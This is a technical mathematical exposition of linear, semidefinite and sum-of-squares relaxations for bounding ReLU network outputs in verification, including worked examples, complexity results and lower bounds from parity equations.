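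The condition $H=M$ says that $\vec h$ is perpendicular to $\vec h-\vec t$. This puts $\vec h$ on the sphere that has $\vec t$ as a diameter, with centre $\vec t/2$ and radius $\sqrt T/2$. The furthest the sphere reaches along $\vec e$ gives an upper limit on the unit's output:

$$h\le\frac{t+\sqrt T}{2}\le\frac{t+\sqrt{(l+u)t-lu}}{2}.$$

If $\vec t$ lies along $\vec e$, then $\sqrt T=|t|$ and the first limit is exactly $\max(0,t)$. The limit loosens as $\vec t$ turns away from $\vec e$.

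For a single unit, the semidefinite relaxation is never tighter than the triangle. The last expression is a curve through the same two end points as the triangle's upper side, and it lies above that side unless $l=-u$. With $l=-1$, $u=4$ and $t=0$, the triangle allows outputs up to 0.8 and the semidefinite relaxation up to 1. The semidefinite relaxation can be tighter when there are several units. Raghunathan and colleagues give the example of $\sigma(x_1+x_2)+\sigma(x_1-x_2)$. If both inputs lie between $-1$ and $1$, the true maximum is 2 and the linear program returns 3, at $x_1=1$ and $x_2=0$. In the semidefinite relaxation, the vectors for the two inputs have length at most 1. The vectors for their sum and difference are the diagonals of a parallelogram, so their squared lengths add up to at most 4 and their lengths to at most $2\sqrt2$. This joint limit on the two weighted sums, which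 the linear program lacks, lowers the bound to $1+\sqrt2\approx2.41$.

### The same example again

The semidefinite relaxation returns 3 for the eight-clause network. Each input vector has squared length at most 1, so the limit above gives $a_i\le(x_i+1)/2$ and $b_i\le(-x_i+1)/2$. The triangles give the same two inequalities, so the maximum is again at most 3.

To attain it, choose four perpendicular vectors of length 1, called $\vec e,\vec f_1,\vec f_2,\vec f_3$, and set

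$$\vec x_i=\vec f_i,\qquad \vec a_i=\frac{\vec e+\vec f_i}{2},\qquad \vec b_i=\frac{\vec e-\vec f_i}{2},\qquad \text{every clause unit}=\vec 0.$$

The part of the matrix that belongs to one gadget, with rows and columns in the order $1,x_i,a_i,b_i$, is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&0&\tfrac12&\tfrac12\\[2pt] 0&1&\tfrac12&-\tfrac12\\[2pt] \tfrac12&\tfrac12&\tfrac12&0\\[2pt] \tfrac12&-\tfrac12&0&\tfrac12\end{pmatrix}.$$

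Every condition holds. The entries for $a_i^2$ and $a_ix_i$ are both $\tfrac12$. The entry for $b_i^2$ is $\tfrac12$ and the entry for $b_ix_i$ is $-\tfrac12$, and they should have opposite signs because the unit's weighted sum is $-x_i$. Each clause unit has value 0 and weighted sum $-2$, so its value is at least as large as both 0 and the weighted sum, and all its products are 0. The output is again $3\cdot(\tfrac12+\tfrac12)=3$.

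Here the relaxation keeps the equation $h^2=ht$ as a constraint between matrix entries but drops the rank-one condition. The matrix has $x_i=0$ in its first row and $x_i^2=1$ on its diagonal. No single number satisfies both, but these are the means of $x_i$ and $x_i^2$ when each input is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability. All the entries for the inputs and the gadget units are likewise the true averages over the eight assignments.

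The relaxation and the true average differ at the clause units. Each assignment makes exactly one clause false, so one clause unit outputs 1, and the true average output is $3-1=2$. The relaxation requires each clause unit to be at least as large as the *average* of its weighted sum, which is $-2$, so all eight can be zero. The relaxation therefore lets the gadgets keep their outputs from the eight assignments while the clause units take the outputs they would have at the centre of the box.

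Combining the two relaxations does not help, because this solution also satisfies all the triangle inequalities. For every 3-SAT formula with $n$ variables, satisfiable or not, each clause unit in this construction has a weighted sum of $-2$ at the origin, so both relaxations return $n$. Tighter relaxations add constraints that link more of the values together.

### Reading an input from the solution

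A relaxation also suggests a candidate input. In the linear program, it is the solution's values for $x$, and in the semidefinite program, it is the corresponding part of the matrix's first row. Running the network on the candidate gives a lower bound on the true maximum. In the example, the origin gives 0, which leaves the maximum somewhere between 0 and 3. (A solver could also return $(1,1,0)$, another optimal solution of the linear program, which gives 2.)

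If the solution of a semidefinite relaxation has rank one, its first row describes an actual run of the network and the candidate is optimal. Azuma, Kim and Yamashita (2025), in *Tight Semidefinite Relaxations for Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks*, state that such a relaxation is exact if and only if it has an optimal solution of rank one. However, Zhang (2020), in *On the Tightness of Semidefinite Relaxations for Certifying Robustness to Adversarial Examples*, points out that interior-point methods, the standard solvers, converge to an optimal solution of the highest rank. If a target has two preimages, the solver therefore tends to return a mixture of them. The bound is then still correct, but another method is needed to find an input.

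### What it costs to solve a linear program

Linear programs can be solved exactly in polynomial time. *On finding exact solutions of linear programs in the oracle model* (2026) describes algorithms that also return a dual certificate, a list of multipliers for the inequalities that proves the bound. The derivation of the bound 3 above was such a certificate, with multiplier 1 for each inequality. Anyone can check a certificate without trusting the solver. Suboptimal multipliers still prove a valid but weaker bound, so a verifier can stop before finding the best ones.

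The number of arithmetic operations in these algorithms grows with the number of digits in the inequalities. For decades it was unknown whether linear programming has a *strongly* polynomial algorithm, whose operation count depends only on the numbers of variables and constraints. *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (Huiberts) counts this question among the two big open problems in optimisation. OpenAI settled it in November 2026 with such an algorithm, and *OpenAI's AI Disproves the Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture in a 57-Page Preprint* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a computer has checked the proofs. When this algorithm solves the triangle relaxation, weights with more digits make each operation slower but do not increase the number of operations.

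### What it costs to solve a semidefinite program

Semidefinite programs are harder to classify because their solutions can be awkward numbers. The conditions

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&x\\x&2\end{pmatrix}\succeq 0,\qquad \begin{pmatrix}2x&2\\2&x\end{pmatrix}\succeq 0,$$

where $\succeq 0$ means positive semidefinite, require $x^2\le 2$ and $x\ge\sqrt2$, so the only solution is $\sqrt2$. Solutions can also be enormous. The condition

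$$\begin{pmatrix}x_{k+1}&x_k\\x_k&1\end{pmatrix}\succeq 0$$

means $x_{k+1}\ge x_k^2$. Starting from $x_1\ge 2$ and repeating it up to $x_{100}$ forces the last number to have more than $2^{99}$ binary digits. Unlike for a linear program, then, the solution itself may be too long to serve as a certificate.

In practice, solvers compute an approximate answer. *Computational complexity of sum-of-squares bounds for copositive programs* (2025) gives the usual guarantee that if the set of solutions contains a ball of radius $R_1$ and lies inside a ball of radius $R_2$, an algorithm can find the optimum to within $\varepsilon$ in time polynomial in the length of the program, $\log(R_2/R_1)$ and $\log(1/\varepsilon)$. This does not guarantee polynomial time for either example, because a single point contains no ball of positive radius, and $\log R_2$ is exponentially large in the chain of squares.

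In the relaxation of a network, the limits on the inputs bound the lengths of the input vectors, and no hidden vector can be longer than the vector of its weighted sum, so $R_2$ is bounded. For the eight-clause network, some positive definite matrix also satisfies every inequality strictly, so the feasible set contains a small ball.

*Sums of squares in polynomial time* (2026) describes it as an open question whether a polynomial-time algorithm can decide exactly if a semidefinite program has a solution. It is not even known whether this problem is in NP, according to *Ramification of Weighted Central Paths and Super-linear Interior-Point Methods for Semi-definite Optimization* (November 2026). Exact inversion of a ReLU network is in NP, so for exact answers, the general problem behind the relaxation has a worse known upper bound than the problem the relaxation is supposed to simplify.

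There is some evidence that exact feasibility is not NP-complete. In the 1990s Ramana showed how to translate any semidefinite program, in polynomial time, into another that has a solution exactly when the first has none. *Optimal Cuts and Optimal Faces of Exact Max-Cut Semidefinite Relaxations* (2026) explains that if every feasible program had a short proof of feasibility, every infeasible program would have a short proof of infeasibility. The problem is therefore either in both NP and coNP or in neither, and it can be NP-complete only if NP = coNP. *A combinatorial approach to Ramana's exact dual for semidefinite programming* (2025) places it in both in a model of computation where each operation on real numbers counts as one step, however many digits the numbers have.

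The upper bound for semidefinite feasibility improved in autumn 2026. The problem is a special case of the existential theory of the reals, and until then the best general bound for that theory was PSPACE, the class of problems that need only a polynomial amount of memory. Meiburg (2026), in *∃ℝ ⊆ CH*, gives a proof, written almost entirely by ChatGPT, that the whole theory is in the counting hierarchy. The first level of this hierarchy is PP, the class of majority questions, and each further level can use the one below it as a subroutine. Semidefinite feasibility is in the third level. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) contains a similar theorem about the reals. Neither result gives a practical algorithm. The exact method in *On the Complexity of p-Order Cone Programs* (2025) takes a number of steps whose exponent grows with the square of the matrix size.

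This rarely matters for verification. If the relaxation's true optimum is 2.9, a solver accurate to 0.01 can exclude the target 3. It matters when the optimum equals the target, as in the eight-clause example, but even the exact optimum would not exclude the target there.

### Growth with the number of neurons

For real networks, the size of the matrix is a bigger obstacle than these questions of exactness. If a network has $N$ inputs and hidden units in total, the linear program has $N$ unknowns, while the semidefinite program has one for nearly every pair of these inputs and units. The second network in the table is a digit classifier with 784 inputs and 350 hidden units, taken from the experiments of Raghunathan and colleagues.

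| | Interval bounds | Linear program | Semidefinite program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upper bound for the eight-clause network (true maximum 2) | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Unknowns, eight-clause network | none | 17 | 170 |
| Unknowns, digit classifier | none | 1,134 | about 645,000 |

On a four-core processor, Raghunathan and colleagues averaged about 5 minutes per image for the linear program and 25 minutes for the semidefinite program. At that rate, running the semidefinite program on all 1,000 of their test images would take one such machine more than 17 days.

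Doubling $N$ quadruples the number of matrix entries. It also makes each step of a standard interior-point method take about eight times as long, because each step factorises matrices of this size, which takes time proportional to $N^3$. For a network with a million neurons, storing the matrix once would take about 4 terabytes, while interval bounds need only two numbers per neuron.

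## How close to the truth can a relaxation get?

In the previous section, the triangle and semidefinite relaxations both returned 3 for a network whose true maximum is 2. Tighter relaxations can close gaps like this one. How much of the gap they close depends on which units they treat together and on how the network is written.

### The single-neuron barrier

Most fast verifiers in 2019 relaxed each ReLU separately and differed mainly in the lines they used to bound it. Salman and colleagues put these methods into one framework. None of them can give a tighter bound than the linear program that uses the full triangle for every unit, when that program also computes the tightest limits it can on each weighted sum. A dual method, which attaches a multiplier to each of the network's equations, can start from the exact network, but Salman and colleagues proved that its best bound still equals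 the triangle bound. They called this limit the convex relaxation barrier. It does not apply to semidefinite relaxations or to methods that relax several units jointly.

They ran 22 processor-years of experiments to measure how much this limit matters. The table shows some results for MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. Robust error is the share of test images that the network can be made to misclassify by changing each pixel by at most $\varepsilon$. An attack gives a lower bound on this error, and a relaxation gives an upper bound.

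| Training | $\varepsilon$ | Attack | Exact solver | Full triangle program | Fast triangle method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 20.4% | 20.4–48.7% | 65.7% | 75.9% |
| On attacked images | 0.1 | 15.9% | 16.3–34.4% | 61.6% | 71.3% |
| Against a relaxation | 0.1 | 13.4% | 14.5% | 17.2% | 18.3% |

The exact solver had a one-hour time limit, so it left some images undecided. Even so, the second row shows that the triangle program overstates the robust error by at least 27 percentage points. Solving the full program instead of using the fast method reduces the overstatement by only about 10 points.

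Salman and colleagues also divided the smallest change that their attacks found to fool each network by the largest change that the triangle program could rule out. On ten MNIST images, this ratio was below 1.5 for networks trained against a relaxation and between 1.5 and 5 for the others. On ten images from CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, it was between 1.5 and 2 for all networks. Part of this gap may come from attacks missing smaller changes that would have fooled the network.

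### Using all the inputs of one unit

The triangle relates a unit's output to its weighted sum and leaves out the inputs that produced the sum. This loses information even in a network with one unit,

$$\max(x,y)=y+\sigma(x-y),$$

with both inputs between 0 and 1. The triangle gives $\sigma(x-y)\le\tfrac12(x-y+1)$, so the total can reach $1.5$ at $x=y=1$. But $x$ is at most 1, so $\sigma(x-y)\le 1-y$, and this inequality lowers the bound to the true maximum of 1.

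Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited*, found all the inequalities of this kind. Suppose a unit has positive weights $w_i$ and inputs between $L_i$ and $U_i$. (For a negative weight, the two limits swap.) Let $\ell(I)$ be the weighted sum, including the bias, when the inputs in a set $I$ are at their lower limits and the others at their upper limits. Whenever $\ell(I)\ge 0$ but lowering one more input $x_k$ would make the sum negative, the unit's output $h$ satisfies

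$$h\;\le\;\sum_{i\in I}w_i(x_i-L_i)+\frac{\ell(I)}{U_k-L_k}\,(x_k-L_k).$$

Together with $h\ge 0$ and $h\ge w\cdot x+b$, these inequalities describe the smallest convex set that contains the unit's behaviour over the whole box.

A unit with 100 inputs can have about $5\times10^{30}$ of these inequalities, but a solver only needs the ones that its current solution violates. To find the most violated one, it can sort the inputs by how far each lies between its limits and add them to $I$ in that order until the next one would make $\ell(I)$ negative. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues reduce this to linear time, so the whole relaxation can be solved in polynomial time.

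The tighter relaxation's gain over the triangle can grow in proportion to the number of inputs. Take the unit $\sigma(x_1+\dots+x_{100}-50)$ with inputs between 0 and 1. When half the inputs are 1 and the rest are 0, the true output is 0. The triangle allows outputs up to 25 at this point, while the tighter relaxation allows only 0, because the point is a corner of the input box and so is not an average of other points in it. In experiments on image classifiers, a fast method that used a few of the tighter relaxation's inequalities certified more images than the full triangle program.

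These inequalities can also beat the semidefinite relaxation. For $\sigma(x_1+x_2)+\sigma(x_1-x_2)$ with inputs between $-1$ and $1$, the first unit is at most $1+x_2$ and the second at most $1-x_2$. The bound is therefore 2, which is exact, while the semidefinite relaxation gives 2.41. But the inequalities don't improve the bound for the eight-clause network. Its gadget units have one input each, so the triangle is already the best description of them. Its clause units are subtracted from the output, so only their lower limits matter, and the inequalities don't change those.

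### Relaxing several units together

Singh and colleagues introduced the first joint relaxation, k-ReLU, in 2019. *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (Mao, Zhang and Vechev, 2024) describes it as adding linear inequalities that link the weighted sums and outputs of up to $k$ units in a layer, chosen from those that could be either on or off. The network for $\max(x,y)$ has only one such unit, so k-ReLU gives the triangle's bound of 1.5 for every $k$. Mao and colleagues therefore study stronger versions that can also use the layer's other values.

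The strongest layer-by-layer relaxation uses the smallest convex set containing all of a layer's possible input-output pairs. In a network with one hidden layer, only the linear output step remains, so the bound is exact and as hard to compute as the true maximum. For the eight-clause network, the bound is 2, which rules out the target 3.

| Upper bound on the output | $\max(x,y)$ | $\sigma(x_1+x_2)+\sigma(x_1-x_2)$ | Eight-clause network |
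|---|---|---|---|
| Triangle | 1.5 | 3 | 3 |
| All inputs of one unit | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Semidefinite | 1.21 | 2.41 | 3 |
| Whole hidden layer | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| True maximum | 1 | 2 | 2 |

With two hidden layers, even the strongest layer-by-layer relaxation can fail. In an example by Mao and colleagues, the inputs lie between $-1$ and $1$, and the first hidden layer computes

$$u_1=\sigma(-x_1-1.5x_2-0.5),\qquad u_2=\sigma(-x_1+1.5x_2-0.5).$$

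The rest of the network computes $|u_1-1|+|u_2-1|$. If both units are on, $u_1+u_2=-2x_1-1\le 1$, so the output is at least 1. If either is off, its term is 1. The smallest output is therefore 1. But the first layer can produce both $(2,0)$ and $(0,2)$, and any convex set containing these points also contains their midpoint $(1,1)$, where the output would be 0. A relaxation that handles one layer at a time cannot rule this point out. Multiplying the output weights by a large enough constant makes the gap as large as we like.

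A relaxation that covers several consecutive layers at once would solve this example, but Mao and colleagues prevent this by separating the two halves of the network with layers that copy their input unchanged. If the relaxation covers at most a fixed fraction of the layers at a time, such as 99%, enough copying layers keep the two halves from appearing in the same group. So for every fraction below 1, some network has an arbitrarily large gap, even if the relaxation describes each group of layers perfectly. Only a relaxation that covers all the layers at once is exact for every network. The proofs have been formalised in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics.

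### The same function in a different network

The copying layers change the bound without changing the function. A simpler example is $\sigma(x)$, which equals $x+\sigma(-x)$. For $x$ between $-1$ and $1$, interval bounds give the exact range, $0$ to $1$, when the function is written as $\sigma(x)$, but they give $-1$ to $2$ when it is written as $x+\sigma(-x)$, because they add the ranges of the two terms. A gap may therefore come from how a network is written rather than from the function it computes.

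Baader, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations*, ask which functions have at least one network with exact bounds on every box of inputs. For interval bounds, they cite a theorem by Mirman and colleagues that rules out $|x|$ and any other function that switches between increasing and decreasing. However, an earlier result shows that for every continuous function on a bounded domain and every error $\varepsilon>0$, some ReLU network has interval bounds within $\varepsilon$ of the true range on every box. Wang and colleagues extended this to other activations and gave the first results on how hard such networks are to construct.

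The triangle relaxation does better on functions of one input. Baader and colleagues prove that every such function that is piecewise linear and either convex or monotone can be computed by a network for which the relaxation is exact. A convex function with $k$ kinks can be written with one unit per kink, each opening to the left or the right, and the relaxation is exact for all $2^k$ of these networks. If a verifier always uses $h\ge0$ as its only lower bound on a unit, its relaxation is exact for essentially one of them.

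With two inputs, no finite ReLU network that computes even a function as simple as $\max(x,y)$ has exact triangle bounds on every box. To prove this, Baader and colleagues choose a point where $x=y$ and a small box around it in which every unit either never switches or switches exactly along the line $x=y$. Such a box exists because a finite network has finitely many kinks. They then show that a single unit can replace all the switching units without loosening the bounds. The resulting network must be $y+\sigma(x-y)$. Once the box is rescaled to the unit square, its triangle upper bound is 1.5, while the true maximum is 1.

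The words "on every box" matter here. Suppose the true output range on one particular input set is from $a$ to $b$. Mao and colleagues append a few units that clip the output $z$ to this range, for example

$$b-\sigma\big(b-a-\sigma(z-a)\big).$$

The function stays the same on that input set, and the relaxation becomes exact. This has been presented as an advantage of joint relaxations over single-neuron ones, but clipping makes interval bounds exact on that set too, and it requires knowing the answer in advance. The maximum function is better evidence for the advantage. A relaxation that uses all the inputs of one unit is exact for the network $y+\sigma(x-y)$ on every box, and nesting it gives exact bounds for the maximum of any number of inputs.

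Training can also produce networks with small gaps, as in the third row of the MNIST table. The best certified networks usually come from training against interval bounds, even though these are the loosest relaxation. According to Baader and colleagues, tighter relaxations give training objectives that are harder to optimise, while interval training restricts the network so strongly that its ordinary accuracy falls.

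### When is a semidefinite relaxation exact?

Zhang answers this question for a problem close to inversion. Among the inputs whose outputs are within a tolerance $r$ of a target $y^*$, the problem is to find the one nearest to a reference input $a$. For a single unit, this means minimising $|x-a|$ subject to $|\sigma(x)-y^*|\le r$.

In the geometric picture from the previous section, the input becomes a vector $\vec x$ that may point away from $\vec e$, and the relaxed output lies on or inside the sphere with $\vec x$ as a diameter. If $y^*>r$, the vectors $\vec x$ whose sphere comes within $r$ of $y^*\vec e$ form a region bounded by a hyperbola whose tip is on the line through $\vec e$. The relaxation finds the point of this region nearest to $a\vec e$. If that point is the tip, it corresponds to an actual input and the relaxation is exact. If $a\vec e$ is too far away, a point on the side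 of the hyperbola is closer than the tip, and the relaxation underestimates the distance.

For positive targets and $a\le 0$, the relaxation is loose exactly when

$$\frac{(y^*)^2}{y^*+|a|}\;\le\; r\;<\;y^*.$$

Suppose $y^*=1$ and $a=-1$. When $r=0.4$, the nearest valid input is $0.6$, and the relaxation returns the correct distance, 1.6. When $r=0.8$, the nearest valid input is $0.2$, so the correct distance is 1.2, but the relaxation returns about 1.04.

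Zhang extends this to one hidden layer with weight matrix $W$ and no biases, where the layer's outputs are all visible. Let $y_{\min}$ be the smallest target value and let $\kappa=\|W\|^2\,\|(WW^\top)^{-1}\|_\infty$. The relaxation is exact if

$$r<\frac{y_{\min}}{2(1+\kappa)}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \|Wa-y^*\|_\infty<\frac{y_{\min}^2}{2r\kappa}.$$

The first condition keeps every output within $r$ of a number greater than $r$, so every output is positive and every unit must be on. The original problem is then convex, so the theorem proves the semidefinite relaxation exact in a case that an ordinary convex solver could handle without it.

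Adding a second layer usually makes the relaxation inexact. Applying $\sigma$ twice gives the same function as applying it once, but in the relaxation the second unit replaces the ball of allowed hidden vectors with another hyperbolic region. A hidden vector can then turn away from $\vec e$ while getting only slightly longer, which brings the relaxed input closer to $a\vec e$. In the example with $r=0.4$, the second unit lowers the relaxation's answer from the correct 1.6 to about 1.43.

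Zhang tested the relaxation on the layers of a convolutional digit classifier, using the output for one image as the target and another image as the reference. The relaxation was always exact for the first layer and never exact for two or more layers. The first layer has more outputs than inputs, so $WW^\top$ has no inverse and the theorem does not apply. The relaxation is evidently exact for one layer more often than the theorem guarantees.

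Azuma and colleagues study the verification problem, which asks for the largest or smallest output over a given input set. For a single unit, they prove that the relaxation is exact if the midpoint of the input range turns the unit on. This condition is not necessary. When maximising the output of a unit whose weighted sum lies between $l<0$ and $u>0$, the formula in the previous section is exact as long as $l\ge-3u$. For $l=-8$ and $u=1$, it gives about 1.45 instead of the true maximum of 1. The single-unit result also holds for layers with a diagonal weight matrix and a box of inputs, because each unit then has its own input.

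They also state, incorrectly, that the relaxation is exact for every network with one hidden layer when the inputs form a ball. One counterexample uses six ReLU units to compute $\sum_i|w_i\cdot x|$ on the unit disc, where $w_1,w_2,w_3$ are unit vectors at angles of $0^\circ$, $60^\circ$ and $120^\circ$. The true maximum is 2. In the relaxation, the two input coordinates can be perpendicular vectors of length $1/\sqrt2$, both perpendicular to $\vec e$. Every weighted sum then has length $1/\sqrt2$, so each unit can output $1/(2\sqrt2)$, and the total is $3/\sqrt2\approx2.12$. The proof fails because it treats certain coefficients as constants although they depend on the hidden vectors.

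### Doubly nonnegative relaxations

We can tighten a semidefinite relaxation by requiring some of the matrix entries to be nonnegative. Each weighted sum $t$ equals $h-g$, where $h=\sigma(t)$ and $g=\sigma(-t)$ are nonnegative and their product is zero. The distances from the inputs to their limits are also nonnegative. The product of any two of these quantities is nonnegative, so we can require every matrix entry that represents such a product to be at least zero. A positive semidefinite matrix with no negative entries is called doubly nonnegative.

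Brown and colleagues showed in 2022 that a stronger condition makes the relaxation exact for every ReLU network. The matrix must be completely positive, meaning it equals $BB^\top$ for some matrix $B$ without negative entries. The resulting problem is convex, but even testing whether a matrix is completely positive is NP-hard. The doubly nonnegative condition is the simplest tractable approximation to complete positivity.

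In *(DNN)²*, Zhang, Papalia and colleagues (2026) compared the doubly nonnegative relaxation with exact answers on small networks with random weights. They varied the width and depth and drew 100 networks for each design. The relaxation was exact in all but two cases, while the ordinary semidefinite bounds became looser as the networks grew. All the networks had two inputs, and the deeper ones had only four units per layer. Zhang and colleagues leave open whether the relaxation stays this tight for larger, trained networks.

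The doubly nonnegative relaxation is not tight in the worst case. Its bound for the eight-clause network is still 3, because the matrix in the previous section already satisfies the new conditions. All the matrix's entries for the inputs and gadget units are averages over real assignments, so the required products are nonnegative. Each clause unit has $h=0$ and $g=2-s\cdot x$. The entry for the product of two such $g$ values is $4+s\cdot s'$, which is at least 1, and the entries for their products with the gadget outputs are at least $\tfrac12$.

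Solving the relaxation also takes a lot of time and memory. Zhang and colleagues timed it on networks with $k$ inputs, $k$ hidden layers of $k$ units, and $k$ outputs. The standard solver ran out of memory at $k=11$, when the network had fewer than 150 neurons. Their faster method replaces the large matrix with $YY^\top$, where $Y$ has two columns, and its running time grew roughly linearly in their test. This smaller problem is not convex, so the solver may stop at a local optimum whose value might not be a valid bound.

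To check the faster method's solution, one can search for a certificate that it is optimal for the full relaxation. This search never certified a suboptimal solution, and the method found and certified the optimum in 84% to 100% of cases, depending on the network design. But the search solves a semidefinite program as large as the original one, so for now certifying a bound still requires the computation that the faster method was meant to avoid.

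## Does a hard or loose relaxation show that the network problem is hard?

A relaxation's bound may be far from the true maximum or take too long to compute, but neither failure proves that the network problem itself is hard. If a fast relaxation is exact on a class of networks, then maximisation is easy on that class. It follows that if maximisation is hard, every fast relaxation has a gap on some networks.

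### When the bound is loose

Very easy problems can have very loose relaxations. Brown, Schmerling and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified View of SDP-based Neural Network Verification through Completely Positive Programming*, tested 100 random networks with two inputs and one hidden layer of ten units. These problems are easy to solve exactly, because the ten units divide the input plane into at most 56 regions and one linear program per region is enough. The doubly nonnegative relaxation was often exact, but dropping its requirement that the matrix entries be nonnegative raised the relative errors, typically to between 243 and about 51,000.

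Parity equations show that the same thing can happen at every size, even with much stronger relaxations. Let each variable be $+1$ or $-1$. A parity equation fixes the product of three variables, as in $x_1x_2x_3=-1$. Written with bits instead of signs, it is a linear equation modulo 2, so Gaussian elimination, which adds equations to remove variables, can decide in polynomial time whether a system of parity equations has a solution. If there is no solution, the method finds a set of equations that add up to $0=1$, which is a short proof that none exists.

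The clause units from the earlier reductions turn such a system into a ReLU network. Each equation rules out four of the eight sign patterns $s$ for its three variables, and each ruled-out pattern gets a unit $\sigma(s\cdot x-2)$. Suppose there are $m$ equations, and let $d_i$ be the number that contain $x_i$. With all inputs between $-1$ and $1$, the network computes

$$F(x)=\sum_i d_i\big(\sigma(x_i)+\sigma(-x_i)\big)-\sum_{\text{equations}}\;\sum_{s}\sigma(s\cdot x-2).$$

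When every input is $\pm1$, the first sum is $3m$ and each violated equation subtracts 1. Fractional inputs give no advantage, because moving $x_i$ away from zero increases the first sum at rate $d_i$. At most one of an equation's four units is on at a time, so the amount subtracted by the $d_i$ equations containing $x_i$ grows at a rate of at most $d_i$. The maximum of $F$ is therefore $3m$ minus the smallest number of equations that an assignment can violate. Inverting the network with target $3m$ means solving the system, which Gaussian elimination does in polynomial time.

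The triangle and semidefinite relaxations return $3m$ for every such network, whether or not the system has a solution, for the same reason as in the eight-clause network. That network is itself a parity network apart from the factors $d_i$, and its eight clauses are equivalent to the two equations $x_1x_2x_3=1$ and $x_1x_2x_3=-1$. These equations obviously contradict each other, but neither relaxation detects the contradiction.

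### The sum-of-squares hierarchy

Stronger semidefinite relaxations also fail on parity networks. The sum-of-squares hierarchy, also called the Lasserre hierarchy, is a series of increasingly tight relaxations numbered by a degree $d$. For variables that are $\pm1$, the relaxation of degree $d$ assigns a number $\tilde{\mathbb E}[p]$ to every polynomial $p$ of degree at most $d$. This number stands for the average of $p$ over some set of solutions. The assignment must be linear and satisfy

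$$\tilde{\mathbb E}[1]=1,\qquad \tilde{\mathbb E}[x_i^2f]=\tilde{\mathbb E}[f],\qquad \tilde{\mathbb E}[f^2]\ge 0,$$

whenever the polynomials in brackets have degree at most $d$. Each equation of the original problem must also hold after multiplication by any polynomial that keeps the degree within $d$. True averages meet all these conditions, but so do some assignments that come from no set of solutions. Researchers call any assignment that meets them a pseudo-expectation.

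The condition on squares requires a matrix of these numbers to be positive semidefinite, so each relaxation is a semidefinite program. With $n$ variables, the degree-$d$ relaxation has up to about $n^d$ unknowns. The relaxation is exact by degree $2n$, but its size at that degree is exponential in $n$.

The contradiction in the eight-clause network disappears at degree 3, because $\tilde{\mathbb E}[x_1x_2x_3]$ cannot be both $1$ and $-1$. But suppose we choose $m=cn$ parity equations at random, for a large constant $c$. With high probability, no assignment satisfies more than slightly over half of them, yet for some constant $\alpha>0$, the relaxation of degree $\alpha n$ still has a solution that satisfies them all. Grigoriev proved this in 2001, and Schoenebeck rediscovered it in 2008 in *Linear Level Lasserre Lower Bounds for Certain k-CSPs*.

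In *SOS Lecture 3*, Barak constructs the false solution from short deductions. Each equation gives the value of one product of three variables. If $x_1x_2x_3=-1$ and $x_3x_4x_5=1$, multiplying them gives $x_1x_2x_4x_5=-1$, because $x_3^2=1$. Barak makes every deduction of this kind in which each product has at most a fixed multiple of $n$ variables, then assigns 0 to every product that still has no value.

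To reach a contradiction, the deductions would have to combine equations until every variable cancelled. In a sparse random system, small sets of equations share few variables, so multiplying $k$ of them leaves at least $k/10$ variables uncancelled. Each deduction at most doubles the number of equations combined, so the deductions would first have to combine a medium-sized set, whose product has more variables than the construction allows. Gaussian elimination, by contrast, can work with equations of any length.

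The condition on squares also holds. Two products are in the same group if the construction gives their ratio a nonzero value. Pairs of products from different groups contribute nothing to $\tilde{\mathbb E}[f^2]$, and each group contributes the square of a single number.

The false solution also works for the network. We replace $\sigma(x_i)$ by $(1+x_i)/2$ and $\sigma(-x_i)$ by $(1-x_i)/2$, and set every clause unit to 0. These are the values the units would have if the inputs solved the system. On any few variables, a pseudo-expectation is a true average over assignments that satisfy the equations among them, so the conditions on each unit still hold, at a degree lower by a few. The relaxed output is $3m$, while the true maximum is slightly above $2.5m$. *CSP Gaps and Reductions in the Lasserre Hierarchy* (Tulsiani, 2008) develops this kind of argument further, and according to Barak it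 shows that sum-of-squares lower bounds generally still hold after gadget reductions.

Other constraint types are exceptions too. *Proof Complexity Meets Algebra* proves that for every finite set of constraint types, either deductions on a bounded number of variables at a time refute every unsatisfiable system of those constraints, or some of these systems have no sum-of-squares refutation of degree below a constant times $n$.

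### Does noise rescue the inference?

Gaussian elimination works only if we want to satisfy every equation. Håstad proved that for every $\varepsilon>0$, it is NP-hard to distinguish systems in which some assignment satisfies a fraction $1-\varepsilon$ of the equations from systems in which none satisfies more than $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$. Deciding whether the parity network's output can reach $3m$ is therefore easy, but deciding whether it can reach $(3-\varepsilon)m$ is NP-hard.

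Barak uses this to explain why the hierarchy fails. Semidefinite relaxations change continuously, so they barely distinguish between satisfying all the equations and satisfying almost all of them. If they could solve the easy problem, they would probably also solve the noisy one, which is NP-hard. *Notes on Computational Hardness of Hypothesis Testing* (2019) likewise suggests that sum-of-squares lower bounds show the limits of noise-tolerant algorithms. On this view, a loose bound is evidence that the noisy version is hard, even when the exact version is easy.

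That weaker claim now has a counterexample too. Kothari, Lin and Manohar (2026), in *Strongly Refuting Semirandom Linear Systems in Subexponential Time*, study much larger systems, with about $2^{3n/\log n}$ equations and random right-hand sides. Their algorithm proves that no assignment satisfies more than a fraction $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ of the equations. It divides the $n$ coefficients of each equation into $\tfrac12\log n$ blocks, sorts the equations by their last block, and adds pairs whose last blocks match, which cancels that block. Repeating this for every block leaves only equations of the form $0=0$ or $0=1$.

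Suppose some assignment satisfied a fraction $\tfrac12+\varepsilon$ of the original equations. At worst, each step would roughly square the excess over one half, so an excess of at least about $\varepsilon^{\sqrt n}$ would remain at the end. If the fraction of final equations that read $0=0$ is closer to one half than that, no such assignment exists.

The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the number of equations and less than exponential in $n$. On some of these systems, the sum-of-squares hierarchy needs degree proportional to $n$, which usually means time exponential in $n$. Kothari and colleagues prove this for equations with about $n/\log n$ variables each. An equation with $n/2$ variables is a polynomial of degree $n/2$, so a relaxation of lower degree could not express it. The algorithm is only modestly faster than the hierarchy, but it tolerates noise.

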